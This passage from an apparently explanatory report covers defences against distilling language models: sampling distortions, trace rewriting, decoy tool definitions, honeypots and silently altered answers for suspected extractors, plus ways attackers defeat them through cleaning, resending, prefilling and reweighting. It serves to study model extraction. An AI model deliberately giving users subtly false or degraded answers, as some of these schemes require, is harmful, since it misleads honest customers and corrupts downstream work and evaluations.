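Replacing "Then" with "So" does no harm, but a high score can also raise the probability of an absurd word from one in a thousand to one in eight, and the teacher then has to continue from that word.

Savani and colleagues protected a 7-billion-parameter teacher distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model of about the same size. The proxy and student came from different families, so the provider evidently doesn't need to guess the extractor's model exactly.

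The main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Libon and colleagues summarise the original result as the student losing roughly 40 per cent while the teacher lost 20 per cent. The student ended up worse than before it was distilled, while the teacher still solved 70 per cent of the problems. The provider could also spoil the text by raising the temperature, but pushing the student that low would leave the teacher solving only 20 per cent.

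Even so, few customers would accept this trade, because the teacher normally solves about 90 per cent of these problems and a fall to 70 per cent triples its wrong answers.

Weaker settings reduce the teacher's accuracy less, but how well they hinder copying varies a good deal between experiments. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, the teacher's accuracy fell by five points, to 82 per cent, and the student's by 23 points, to 34 per cent. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the same teacher and student models in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*. With the teacher at 84 per cent, their student still scored 55.7 per cent, only about five points less than at the mildest setting they tried. Details of the set-up unrelated to the extractor's skill must therefore affect the results a lot.

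The strength $\lambda$ also needs careful tuning. When Allouah and colleagues used a proxy half the size and left $\lambda$ unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21 per cent. Lowering $\lambda$ by about half brought it back to 82 per cent.

### Mixing in a weaker model

Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper way to estimate how much an output would help a student. If the teacher considers an output much more probable than the proxy does, the output probably shows something that the proxy cannot yet do. They therefore define

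$$V(y) = \log p_T(y) - \log p_S(y)$$

where $p_S$ is the proxy's probability. Putting this into the general formula, and applying it one token at a time, gives

$$p(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\gamma}\, p_S(v)^{\gamma}$$

The method is called Product-of-Experts sampling because it multiplies the probabilities of two models. The weight $\gamma$, instead of $\lambda$, sets its strength, and it needs no gradients.

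Suppose the teacher gives a clever shortcut a probability of 0.7 and a laborious calculation 0.3, while the proxy gives the shortcut only 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.65$, the shortcut's probability falls to about 0.35, so a student sees it about half as often. An out-of-place word like "volcano", which both models give a very low probability, remains very unlikely.

These results are for passive students on GSM8K and on MATH, a benchmark of harder competition problems. Times are relative to the undefended teacher's.

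| Defence | GSM8K: teacher | GSM8K: student | GSM8K: time | MATH: teacher | MATH: student | MATH: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 1.00 | 62% | 15% | 1.00 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 2.93 | 61% | 9% | 3.85 |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 1.64 | 60% | 9% | 2.33 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling harms the student slightly more than Product-of-Experts does, but it nearly triples the time the teacher needs, because it runs two copies of the proxy for each token, while Product-of-Experts runs one. The results on MATH are less certain, because the student's score of 9 per cent under Product-of-Experts has a standard error of almost three points.

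The proxy in these tests was nearly half as big as the teacher. A frontier provider could use a proxy that is tiny compared with its own model, so the relative delay would probably be much smaller. But a tiny proxy might be a poor guide to what a large student can learn, and nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

The weights are surprisingly high, at 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.75 on MATH, and give the proxy more influence on each word than the teacher. The teacher remains accurate on these benchmarks, perhaps because the proxy can do much of the school mathematics itself. A customer who pays for the stronger model might notice a bigger difference on work that only the teacher can do.

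### Training the defence into the teacher

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, avoid the delay by changing the teacher in advance. They retrain only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and leave the rest alone. For each token $y_t$ in the training text, the procedure in effect minimises

$$-\log p_T(y_t) - \lambda\, m_t\, \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

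The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from the proxy's, so the second term rewards the teacher for writing text to which the proxy assigns low probability. The factor $m_t$ is 1 in the reasoning and 0 in the final answer, which limits the deliberate distortion to the reasoning.

After 100 training steps on GSM8K problems, the teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on a set of science questions. The students did far worse, with one student, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, scoring 22.7 points lower on GSM8K and 39 points lower on common-sense questions, even though the defence was trained only on mathematics.

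The size of the students' losses is hard to interpret because the paper gives two different baselines. In one place the baseline is students distilled from the undefended teacher, and in another it is the student models before any distillation. If the first is correct, the defence might only have stopped the students from learning, but if the second is correct, it must have damaged skills they already had.

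The method's strength also has to be set carefully. At a third of the chosen strength, it protected the teacher only modestly, and at about three times the chosen strength, the teacher's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

DOGe pushes the teacher away from the proxy, while Product-of-Experts pulls it closer, yet both made passive students worse. One explanation is that the best training text may lie somewhere in between, because a student struggles to imitate text very unlike its own and learns little from text it could have written itself. The results could also mean that researchers do not yet understand well what makes a text useful for training.

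Dao and colleagues pursue the same aim as antidistillation sampling, but do so by training in advance. They leave the teacher unchanged and add an adapter, a small module that adjusts its token scores. During training, they use a proxy student to find where imitation is fragile, and the adapter learns to shift probability there, mainly among words that are already likely. Other parts of the training keep the output close to the original teacher's. When protection conflicts with staying close to the teacher, the procedure gives protection more weight so that keeping the output fluent does not undo the defence. The provider can later change the adapter's strength without retraining it.

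The adapter protects slightly better than antidistillation sampling. With the teacher at 79 to 80 per cent on GSM8K, the student scored 47.7 per cent with the adapter and 50.8 per cent with antidistillation sampling. The adapter is also much faster. A batch of 64 responses took 25.8 seconds with the undefended teacher, 31.5 seconds with the adapter and 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling also used nearly twice as much memory at its peak.

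### Rewriting finished traces

A provider can instead let the teacher finish its reasoning trace and then have another model rewrite it. This doesn't reduce the teacher's accuracy, because the teacher has already reached its answer. But customers no longer see the text the teacher wrote.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, present a method called PART that makes two changes. It removes phrases in which the model talks to itself, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and it moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them. Here is an invented example from the double-billing problem:

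| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Before | Okay, let me look at the duplicates. Hmm, all 14 are between 23:00 and midnight UTC. Wait, the scheduler uses London time, which is an hour ahead in summer. So a bill at 23:30 counts for two different days, and the customer pays twice. |
| After | The customer pays twice because the bill counts for two different days. All 14 duplicates are between 23:00 and midnight UTC. The scheduler uses London time, which is an hour ahead in summer. |

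A person loses almost nothing when an answer gives its conclusion before the reasoning, and may even prefer it that way. But a student model writes from left to right, so if it learns to state the conclusion first, it has to guess before working through the reasoning.

The reason for removing the self-talk comes from how fine-tuning works. If the student gives each token $i$ the probability $p_i$, and the teacher's actual token is $y$, then the squared size of the gradient for the student's output scores is

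$$1 - 2p_y + \sum_i p_i^2$$

A token has almost no influence on training if the student expected it with a probability of 0.99, and a large influence if the probability was 0.01. Words like "Hmm" and "Wait" are hard to predict, so they influence training heavily even though they contain little information. They may also mark where a model goes back to check its work. If so, a student that never sees them could fail to learn this useful habit.

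Ding and colleagues trained students of several sizes on original and rewritten traces, then averaged their scores on four tests of mathematics, programming and science. Rewriting the traces lowered the average from 60.8 to 49.8 for a student with 14 billion parameters, and from 69.8 to 63.7 for one with 32 billion. The larger student still did better with rewritten traces than the smaller one did with the originals. Students trained on many rewritten traces did worse than students trained on fewer original ones.

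A model with 1.5 billion parameters can do the rewriting, which adds only about 4 per cent to the computation for a teacher like R1. In a survey with 31 completed questionnaires, most respondents found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and much more informative than summaries. The survey did not test whether people could still find a mistake in the reasoning.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger effects. Its optimised rewriting cut a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to about 10 per cent, which is close to random guessing. A variant that swapped only 30 tokens in the trace had little effect. On GSM8K, the optimised version reportedly cut the student's accuracy from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent and improved the teacher's.

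Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had released. The median length had fallen from 240 words to two, and 72 per cent of the rewrites had five words or fewer. Most of the rewrites had deleted nearly all the reasoning, so the student model did badly because it had little left to learn from. A provider could get much the same effect by hiding the trace.

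*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, Trace-Guard, which alters only a few influential parts of a trace and keeps the rest coherent. It builds on research showing that some sentences in a trace affect the answer far more than others. The changes are also meant to be hard to detect. PART was not designed to hide its changes, and a simple count of words like "Hmm" identifies 88 per cent of its rewritten traces with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

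### Ordinary paraphrasing does not help

A provider could use a simpler method and have a second model paraphrase each response. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tests this along with other defences that act on finished outputs. It sorts them into three groups: perturbation, which rewords the response; poisoning, which replaces some correct responses with plausible wrong ones; and throttling, which removes part of the response. The comparison excludes methods that act while the teacher is generating the response, such as antidistillation sampling.

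The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its long reasoning mode switched off, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They shared 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general requests. An instruction to the paraphrasing model set the strength of the paraphrasing, from 0 to 1. At 0.3 the model made cautious changes, and at 1.0 it could reorganise the text freely as long as the content stayed correct.

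The first three columns of numbers give the student's scores, as percentages for mathematics and code and on a scale of 1 to 10 for conversation. The last three show how much the teacher's score fell on the same tests, a measure of what customers lose.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation | Customers' loss, maths | Customers' loss, code | Customers' loss, conversation |
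|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – | – | – |
| Paraphrasing, 0.3 | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing, 0.7 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Paraphrasing, 1.0 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.9% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% wrong responses | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 3.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 15% wrong responses | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 12.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 30% wrong responses | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 23.5% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
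| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 83.9% | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13.0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 4.1% | 0% | 0.2% |

Paraphrasing gave no consistent protection. When it was applied at full strength, the student did slightly better at mathematics than with no defence. Customers also got worse code, because the paraphrasing model broke some of the programs it rewrote. With 500 mathematics problems, a three-point difference between two students can easily be luck, so most of the numbers in the student columns are indistinguishable from the baseline.

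Poisoning did more harm to customers than to the student. When 30 per cent of the responses were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter and the student's by 1.2 points.

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly hurt the student, but the result looks unreliable because the teacher's accuracy in mathematics also fell, from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. Deleting the working after the teacher has finished should not make its answers less correct, so the deletion probably also removed many of the answers or left them in a form that the test could not score. The student then trained on these damaged outputs.

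The student may also have learned almost nothing about mathematics from the teacher, in which case no defence could have taken much away. It scored 67.8 per cent on MATH500 after training on undefended outputs, while Zhang and colleagues, in their work on trace inversion, measured 71.2 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size with no distillation. The two tests may have differed in their details.

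Jiang concludes that a response keeps its training value if a change leaves it correct and preserves its meaning. PART is a partial counterexample because it preserves most of the information but still lowers students' scores. This may be because PART works on long reasoning traces and deliberately reverses the order a student needs, whereas an ordinary paraphrase leaves each step before its conclusion.

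### What customers would notice

Customers would notice wrong answers first. Every method that alters the teacher's choice of words can reduce accuracy, because the teacher reasons with the altered text. Benchmarks measure this loss well for school mathematics but give little idea of the effect on a contract or a large program, where one odd word can matter.

The text can also become strange. Savani and colleagues publish examples from antidistillation sampling at several strengths. At a strength that leaves the teacher 82 per cent accurate, a solution about a girl called Betty reads normally until the end, where she becomes "Stingy Betty" and the word "beverage" appears for no reason. At 71 per cent, a trace about a painter's sales begins with "fiber" repeated, followed by a claim that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to communicate. The answer that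 follows is correct. At 28 per cent, much of the trace is fragments of English and Chinese.

Libon and colleagues found that such repetition often continues until the response reaches its maximum length. Customers who pay by the token would pay for all the repeated text.

Dao and colleagues call it "anti-distillation hacking" when a model gives the right answer after nonsensical reasoning. Because this can happen, the teacher's accuracy is a poor measure of what customers lose. A customer who reads only the answer would see nothing wrong, but the trace would be useless to a developer looking for a fault. In a blind check of 50 traces for each method, 36 of those written with the adapter were strictly valid, compared with 31 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no matching check of the undefended teacher, so it is unclear how many of the faults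 the defences caused.

Product-of-Experts seems to produce traces that are easier for people to check than those from antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a person could check each trace, on a scale of 1 to 5, and more of the Product-of-Experts traces got high ratings. A human rater scored 30 of the traces without knowing their origin, and those scores differed from Claude's by 0.4 points on average. Product-of-Experts traces are also often shorter, with less hesitation and fewer repeated checks, which many people would welcome.

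The methods differ in the delay they add for customers. Antidistillation sampling and Product-of-Experts slow down every token. PART can't move the conclusion to the front until a whole section of the trace is complete, so customers would see the reasoning arrive in blocks. DOGe adds no delay, and the adapter increased the teacher's time by about a fifth.

### Whether anyone uses these methods

There is no public evidence that any provider uses antidistillation sampling, Product-of-Experts, DOGe or trace rewriting in a product. Libon and colleagues write that several major providers already deploy output perturbation, but they use the term broadly, and neither of their examples rewords answers to make them harder to learn from. The examples are reasoning summaries and a measure, found in leaked source code for Claude Code, that adds invented tool definitions to the model's instructions.

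Some of these methods are also of little use to the main providers at present. DOGe and PART change only the reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already hide, and deliberately leave the final answer alone. The methods would be more useful to a provider that wanted to show full reasoning again. A trace rewritten by PART would give developers much more information than a one-sentence summary, but it would also give extractors more.

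Customers tolerate fewer changes to answers than to reasoning traces, so answers are harder to protect. A developer may not care if a trace lacks a "Hmm", but Jiang's paraphrasing lowered the teacher's score on code by about a tenth even at its most cautious setting.

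## Giving suspected extractors different outputs

A provider can leave most customers' outputs alone and alter only what suspected extractors receive, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in September 2026. If it suspects the right accounts, it can make changes that are much more damaging than a rewording that reaches everyone. These changes may also delay an extractor longer than a ban would, because a banned extractor notices at once and moves to new accounts, while one that gets subtly bad answers may keep paying for them.

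### Wrong answers to unusual queries

Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi developed an early method of this kind for protecting image classifiers in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. The method, called adaptive misinformation, relies on extractors having too few suitable images. For example, someone who wants to copy a classifier of dog breeds might have to send it pictures of cats. A classifier is usually less confident about images unlike those it trained on, so the method treats low confidence as a sign of extraction.

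The provider trains a second model to give wrong answers. Suppose the real classifier gives an image $x$ the probabilities $f(x)$, the highest of which is $y_{\max}$, and the second model gives it $\hat f(x)$. The customer then receives

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu (y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how confident the classifier must be before the provider trusts the query, and $\nu$ sets how abruptly the answer changes around that point. The researchers used $\nu = 1000$, which makes the formula almost a switch. If $\tau$ were 0.9, for example, an image with a confidence of 0.91 would get almost exactly the true answer, while one with 0.89 would get the wrong answer.

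In a test with 17 kinds of flower, a student trained on 50,000 answers was 14.3 per cent accurate under this defence and 63.6 per cent accurate under prediction poisoning. At these settings, both defences lowered the teacher's accuracy from 98.2 to about 91 per cent, so honest customers got about seven more wrong answers per 100 pictures. Milder settings reduced accuracy for honest customers by less than half a percentage point and still lowered students' accuracy by up to 40 per cent.

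A higher threshold misleads more extractors, but also more honest customers whose photographs are blurred or show rare specimens. The classifier would otherwise have given these customers low-confidence answers that were often correct. The researchers also suggest making the false answers look as confident as the true ones so that attackers cannot filter them out, but honest customers would then also get no warning that an answer might be wrong.

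In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that defences can no longer rely on attackers' queries looking unusual, because large models learn from broad public data and attackers may have similar data. The extraction campaigns against language models support this, since many of the prompts were ordinary tasks such as programming. Honest customers also ask about rare languages and obscure points of law, so an unusual query is weak evidence that the sender is an attacker.

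### Protection without suspects

Cheng and colleagues therefore give up on identifying extractors. Every customer queries the same replacement for the original classifier, and the provider trains this replacement to be accurate on ordinary images but hard to imitate. If $f$ is the original, $d$ the replacement and $s$ a simulated student, the training solves

$$\min_d \max_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x), d(x))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(s(\tilde x), d(\tilde x))\big]$$

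where $L$ measures how much two models disagree. The images $x$ come from the provider's own data, and $\tilde x$ are cropped, distorted or recoloured versions that stand in for an attacker's queries. The first term keeps the replacement close to the original. The second rewards it for answers that the student cannot reproduce even after training on them. The provider trains three replacements with different internal designs and averages their predictions, because a student copies a model of its own design most easily.

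This table gives a student's accuracy on small photographs of 10 or 100 kinds of object. The attacks on probabilities and on labels use different methods.

| Teacher | 10 kinds, probabilities | 10 kinds, labels only | 100 kinds, probabilities | 100 kinds, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.4% | 84.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| MISLEADER | 40.7% | 71.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

Customers' accuracy rose from 94.9 to 95.5 per cent with 10 kinds of object and from 76.7 to 78.2 per cent with 100, probably because the average of three models tends to be more accurate than a single model. But an attacker who used only the labels still got a fairly good copy. The attackers in the table also generated artificial images, so its numbers don't show how well the method works when queries look normal. Cheng and colleagues report that the method often beat other defences by more than five points against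 attackers with realistic images. To use it on a frontier language model, a provider would have to train three replacements and run all of them for every customer.

### Planting useless knowledge

Dai and Dong again single out suspects, but give them true information that is useless for the attacker's purpose. In computer security, such a trap is called a honeypot. For each of three subjects (medicine, finance and law), they had a language model write questions and answers on topics such as the ancient theory of the four humours. They fine-tuned a small model on each candidate topic and kept only the topics that barely changed its test scores. This left 1,500 topics per subject, each linked to three others. The process cost about $5 and took three hours.

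When the system suspects a session, it adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to each answer. If the attacker's software picks its next questions from names in the last answer, it will ask about that topic, and the reply will mention more of them. In a run of 200 queries, about 90% of those sent after detection went to the honeypot.

Averaged over five tests, the student gave the same answer as its teacher 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 44.0 per cent without the defence. The effect depends heavily on how the attacker picks questions, as these results for 500 medical queries show:

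| How the attacker picks questions | Fall in agreement | Share of queries spent on the honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| From names in the last answer | 7.8 points | 75.5% |
| From a fixed pool, by the student's uncertainty | 4.4 points | 29.8% |
| By what the student finds hard in training | 2.6 points | 15.5% |
| From a list written in advance | 2.7 points | 20.0% |
| To resemble ordinary users' questions | 0.9 points | 7.7% |

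The last result is within the variation between runs, and its test most closely resembles a campaign that feeds its own users' conversations into Claude. An attacker who disguised the queries and spread them over 20 sessions lost only 1.1 points, and real campaigns use thousands of accounts.

The system flagged none of 8,242 ordinary test questions, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. It gives the query at position $t$ in a session the suspicion score

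$$s_t = 0.20 + 0.15\,a + 0.15\,k + \min\left(0.35,\ 0.7\,\frac{t+1}{B}\right)$$

and reacts when the score passes 0.6. Here $a$ is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens, $k$ is 1 if it contains words such as "define" or "explain", and $B$ is the attacker's query budget, which a real provider would not know. With a budget of 500, a question scored on its own can reach only about 0.50, so it could never have triggered the defence. An honest student who asks long "explain" questions could pass the threshold after about 70 of them in one session, although none of Dai and Dong's simulated heavy users did.

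The formula also doesn't fit the reported results. Its scores cannot exceed 0.85, but the paper reports an average of 0.86 for attackers. The paper also reports detection by the fifth query, when the formula could not yet flag anyone. The false-positive figures are weak evidence until someone resolves these discrepancies.

### Decoy tools in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. The company confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging a release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The developer Alex Kim read the code the same day and describes two mechanisms against distillation in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026).

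One of them concerns tool definitions, which describe the functions a model can call, such as reading a file. Claude Code can add an instruction to its requests that makes Anthropic's server insert definitions of nonexistent tools. A student model trained on records of such sessions might learn to call these tools and fail. Claude Code adds the instruction only in certain kinds of session, and only when Anthropic has switched the feature on remotely. Neither condition depends on whether the customer looks suspicious, so an honest customer could get the decoys too.

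The other mechanism shortens the text that Claude writes between tool calls. The server returns a summary with a signature, which the server uses to restore the original text for the model in the next turn, much as with an encrypted reasoning block. In the leaked version, only Anthropic staff could receive these summaries. locoremind's *Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026) quotes a code comment that calls the feature a "POC" (proof of concept), with access limited while the company measured delay and capacity. Anthropic's current progress updates are similar.

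The code shows that Anthropic built these mechanisms, but not how widely it used them. Libon and colleagues cite Kim's article as evidence that providers have deployed both, which overstates what the article reports, at least for the summaries. locoremind concludes that the decoys were inactive in the public program, but bases this on a placeholder file that may not match what customers installed.

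It's also unclear how well the decoys could work. The server creates the false tool definitions after the request has left the customer's computer, so someone recording traffic there would not normally see them. The decoys could still reach the training data if Claude mentioned or called a false tool, but then an honest customer's program would also have to handle references to a tool that doesn't exist. Anthropic may have solved this on its servers, which the leak did not expose.

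Kim estimated that a serious extractor could work out how to bypass both mechanisms after about an hour with the code. Summarizer's *Anti-Distillation Mechanisms*, a digest of a programmers' discussion, reports a similar view that the leak destroyed the secrecy the decoys needed.

### When the suspicion is wrong

Suppose the developer whose program bills some people twice sends the same code dozens of times to test a fix, and the provider mistakes this for extraction. If the provider refuses to answer, the developer loses some time, complains or uses another model. If it silently returns a fix that fails on the night the clocks change, the developer may install it and discover the fault months later, with no reason to suspect the provider. An altered answer about a drug dose could do far more harm.

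Silently altering outputs also makes it harder for the provider to find its own mistakes. Customers who are refused complain, which helps the provider see where its classifier goes wrong, but customers who are misled will mostly think the model made an ordinary error. If the misled customers include people who test AI models, their published results will be wrong too, including results on safety.

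Giving false answers to suspected extractors can harm other people even when the suspicion is correct. False answers sent to a transfer station's accounts would also reach its ordinary customers. A student model that has learned false medical facts may also repeat them to its own users, who had no part in the copying.

A provider with strong evidence of extraction can close the account. Silently altering the answers instead only gains time until the extractor's quality checks reveal the change. The best case for alteration is that extractors have no right to good answers and that open refusals help them adapt. A provider that alters answers should require stronger evidence than it would for a ban, because a customer can appeal against a ban but not against a change they don't know about.

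### Less harmful versions

Harmless decoys avoid the worst effects of wrongly suspecting a customer. In Dai and Dong's system, that customer would still get the model's normal answer, followed by a sentence about something irrelevant. The extra sentence may still mislead. Its facts are true, but the system picks the topic without regard to the question and may then claim that the two have "similarities". A medical student, for example, could mistake an obsolete theory for a relevant one. Keeping the normal answer also limits the protection, since an attacker who ignores the extra sentence still has a good answer to train on.

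A provider could disclose in its terms of service that it alters some outputs. Customers could then decide whether to accept the risk, but a customer who received a strange answer still could not tell whether it had been altered. Attaching a notice to each altered answer would solve that problem but also alert the extractor, so the provider might as well refuse to answer. The provider could instead tell customers afterwards which answers it had changed and let them appeal, which would help those who had not yet acted on the answers. The provider could also promise unaltered outputs to customers who verify their identity, but this would protect established businesses better than students or small developers, and would give extractors another reason to buy verified accounts.

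Outside auditors could check how often a provider alters honest customers' answers and test whether the defence works. The provider could disclose the defence to them without alerting extractors. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence with unclear assumptions can create false assurance, and a secret one is even harder for outsiders to assess.

A provider could also change only content that no honest customer reads, but there is little of it. Developers use token probabilities and visible reasoning traces, and the model uses tool definitions, so false definitions could affect its work. The hidden reasoning trace is a better candidate because customers are not supposed to see it. When a classifier detects that a model is writing out its hidden trace, the provider could substitute a false one. This would be fairly safe if the response matched the hidden text almost word for word. With weaker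 evidence, the provider might give a false explanation to a customer who had only asked the model to justify its answer.

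## What an attacker can do with the data after collecting it

A provider can't control or see what an attacker does with its outputs after sending them. The attacker can clean the text, choose which examples the student model should learn most from, or continue training the student by other means. Defences that reword outputs did well in tests where the attacker trained on the text unchanged, but researchers have since repeated some of those tests with attackers who try harder.

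### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues reran the original test of antidistillation sampling, which steers a teacher towards words that are bad training material. They used the same teacher, student and 5,231 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and changed only what the attacker did. They focused on five settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70 per cent of the problems.

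In the original test, students trained on the teacher's traces did worse than the undistilled model at the stronger of these settings. When the attacker deleted repeated passages before training, students did better than the undistilled model at all five settings. The deletion required no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence.

In one published trace, the defended teacher correctly calculates how many minutes a man spends on his dog each day, then fills the rest of the response with lines that contain only "xD". A customer can ignore those lines, but a student model trains on all of them. Once a model has repeated itself a few times, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation, so a small intervention by the defence can spoil a large part of the text. Repetition is also the easiest kind of damage for a program to find.

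Single out-of-place words are harder to find. Libon and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, to mark them for deletion. The student then lost about as much accuracy as the teacher, so the defence hurt copiers no more than customers. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only a little. Deleting words to which the student assigned low probability gave worse results than deleting repetitions alone, probably because the student needed to learn some of those words.

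An attacker with more requests than prompts can also resend the prompts that got bad answers. With the total fixed at 5,231 requests, this helped very little, because each repeat used a request that could have gone to another prompt. With twice as many requests, students trained on output from the three mildest settings of the defence performed almost as well as students trained on ordinary output. The extra 5,231 requests are about as many as eight accounts sent on average in the campaigns of February 2026. Resending made almost no difference when the teacher ran without the defence, so the extra requests helped mainly by undoing the damage the defence had caused.

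Some APIs also let the customer write the beginning of the model's response. Starting every response with the same ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about five more points, and with enough requests students recovered almost completely at all five settings. This works because a fixed first word makes the teacher more certain of the words that follow, so the defence changes fewer of them. The defence can change the teacher's most likely word only where another word is nearly as likely. If the top two words have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, then at a temperature of 1 the defence can reverse their order by shifting the difference between their scores by ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, it needs a shift of about 3.9.

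A provider can remove this option, as Anthropic has done for its newer models, but it cannot stop an attacker from deleting repetitions. The defence held at the strongest setting tested, where extra requests hardly helped the attacker, but the teacher is also of little use to customers at that strength. At one of the strong settings, the teacher gave no right answer in 16 tries for a third of the prompts.

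### Giving the best examples more weight

An attacker can vary how strongly the student model learns from each example instead of cleaning the text. Allouah and colleagues describe this as a game between the provider and the attacker, in which the provider's strategy is their rule for choosing less instructive outputs.

For a given prompt, let $p_T$ be the teacher's normal distribution over possible outputs, $p$ the distribution that the provider releases after altering it, and $q$ the one that the student in effect trains on. If the attacker counts one trace three times and drops another, $q$ differs from $p$. As before, $V(y)$ is the value of the output $y$ as training material. The game is

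$$\min_{p:\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_T)\,\le\,\varepsilon}\ \ \max_{q:\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\,\le\,\rho}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,[V(y)]$$

The provider chooses $p$ to make the training data as poor as possible, knowing that the attacker will then choose the $q$ that makes it most useful. The KL divergence, averaged over prompts, can be at most $\varepsilon$, which keeps the released outputs close enough to normal for customers. The parameter $\rho$ limits how selective the attacker can be, and an attacker with $\rho = 0$ is passive.

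If one side's choice is fixed, the other side's best response is an exponential tilt:

$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\eta V(y)}, \qquad p^*(y) \propto p_T(y)\,e^{-\lambda V(y)}$$

The attacker tilts towards valuable outputs and the provider away from them. The budgets determine the strengths $\eta$ and $\lambda$. To see why this form is best for the attacker, write $Z$ for the sum of $p(y)e^{\eta V(y)}$ over all outputs. Then for any $q$,

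$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_q[V] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The left side is what the attacker wants to maximize, the average value minus a penalty for moving away from the released data. On the right, $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative. The attacker therefore does best by choosing $q = q^*$, which makes the last term zero. The provider's formula follows the same way, with the sign of $V$ reversed.

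Here is an example with three possible outputs and a strength of 0.5 on both sides:

| Output | Value $V$ | Teacher's normal probability | After the provider's tilt | After the student's tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 2 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Partial solution | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Bare answer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average value | | 1.50 | 1.24 | 1.50 |

The provider multiplies each probability by $e^{-0.5V}$, the student multiplies it by $e^{0.5V}$, and the two factors cancel. The student loses a little efficiency because training relies more heavily on fewer examples. By a standard formula, 10,000 traces weighted this way are as useful as about 8,900 unweighted ones.

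The cancellation is exact only under strong assumptions: the set of possible outputs is finite, both sides use the same values $V$, and the attacker has enough data to see all the outputs. The attacker can reweight the outputs it receives but cannot create new ones, so it could not recover a full solution that the provider never released. The provider's formula is the best response to a fixed student. A provider that expected reweighting would instead minimise $\log Z$, which gives the most valuable outputs more weight than a plain average does. Allouah and colleagues prove that this full game has an optimal pair of choices, but they tested defences based on the simpler formula.

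In their experiments, the attacker estimated each trace's value from how much training on it would improve the student on a separate set of problems. These are the students' scores on GSM8K and on the harder MATH benchmark:

| Defence | GSM8K, passive | GSM8K, reweighted | MATH, passive | MATH, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 34% | 52% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
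| Product-of-Experts | 39% | 49% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

Reweighting raised the student's accuracy by about 50 per cent in relative terms on both benchmarks against antidistillation sampling, a gain of 17 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.5 on MATH. The relative gains against Product-of-Experts, which mixes in a weaker model, were 26 and 44 per cent. Reweighting did not improve the accuracy of students of an undefended teacher.

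On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered a passive student's accuracy by 23 points. When the student reweighted the data, its accuracy fell by only about five points, roughly as much as the teacher's. Product-of-Experts does slightly better, lowering the teacher's accuracy by about six points and the student's by seven.

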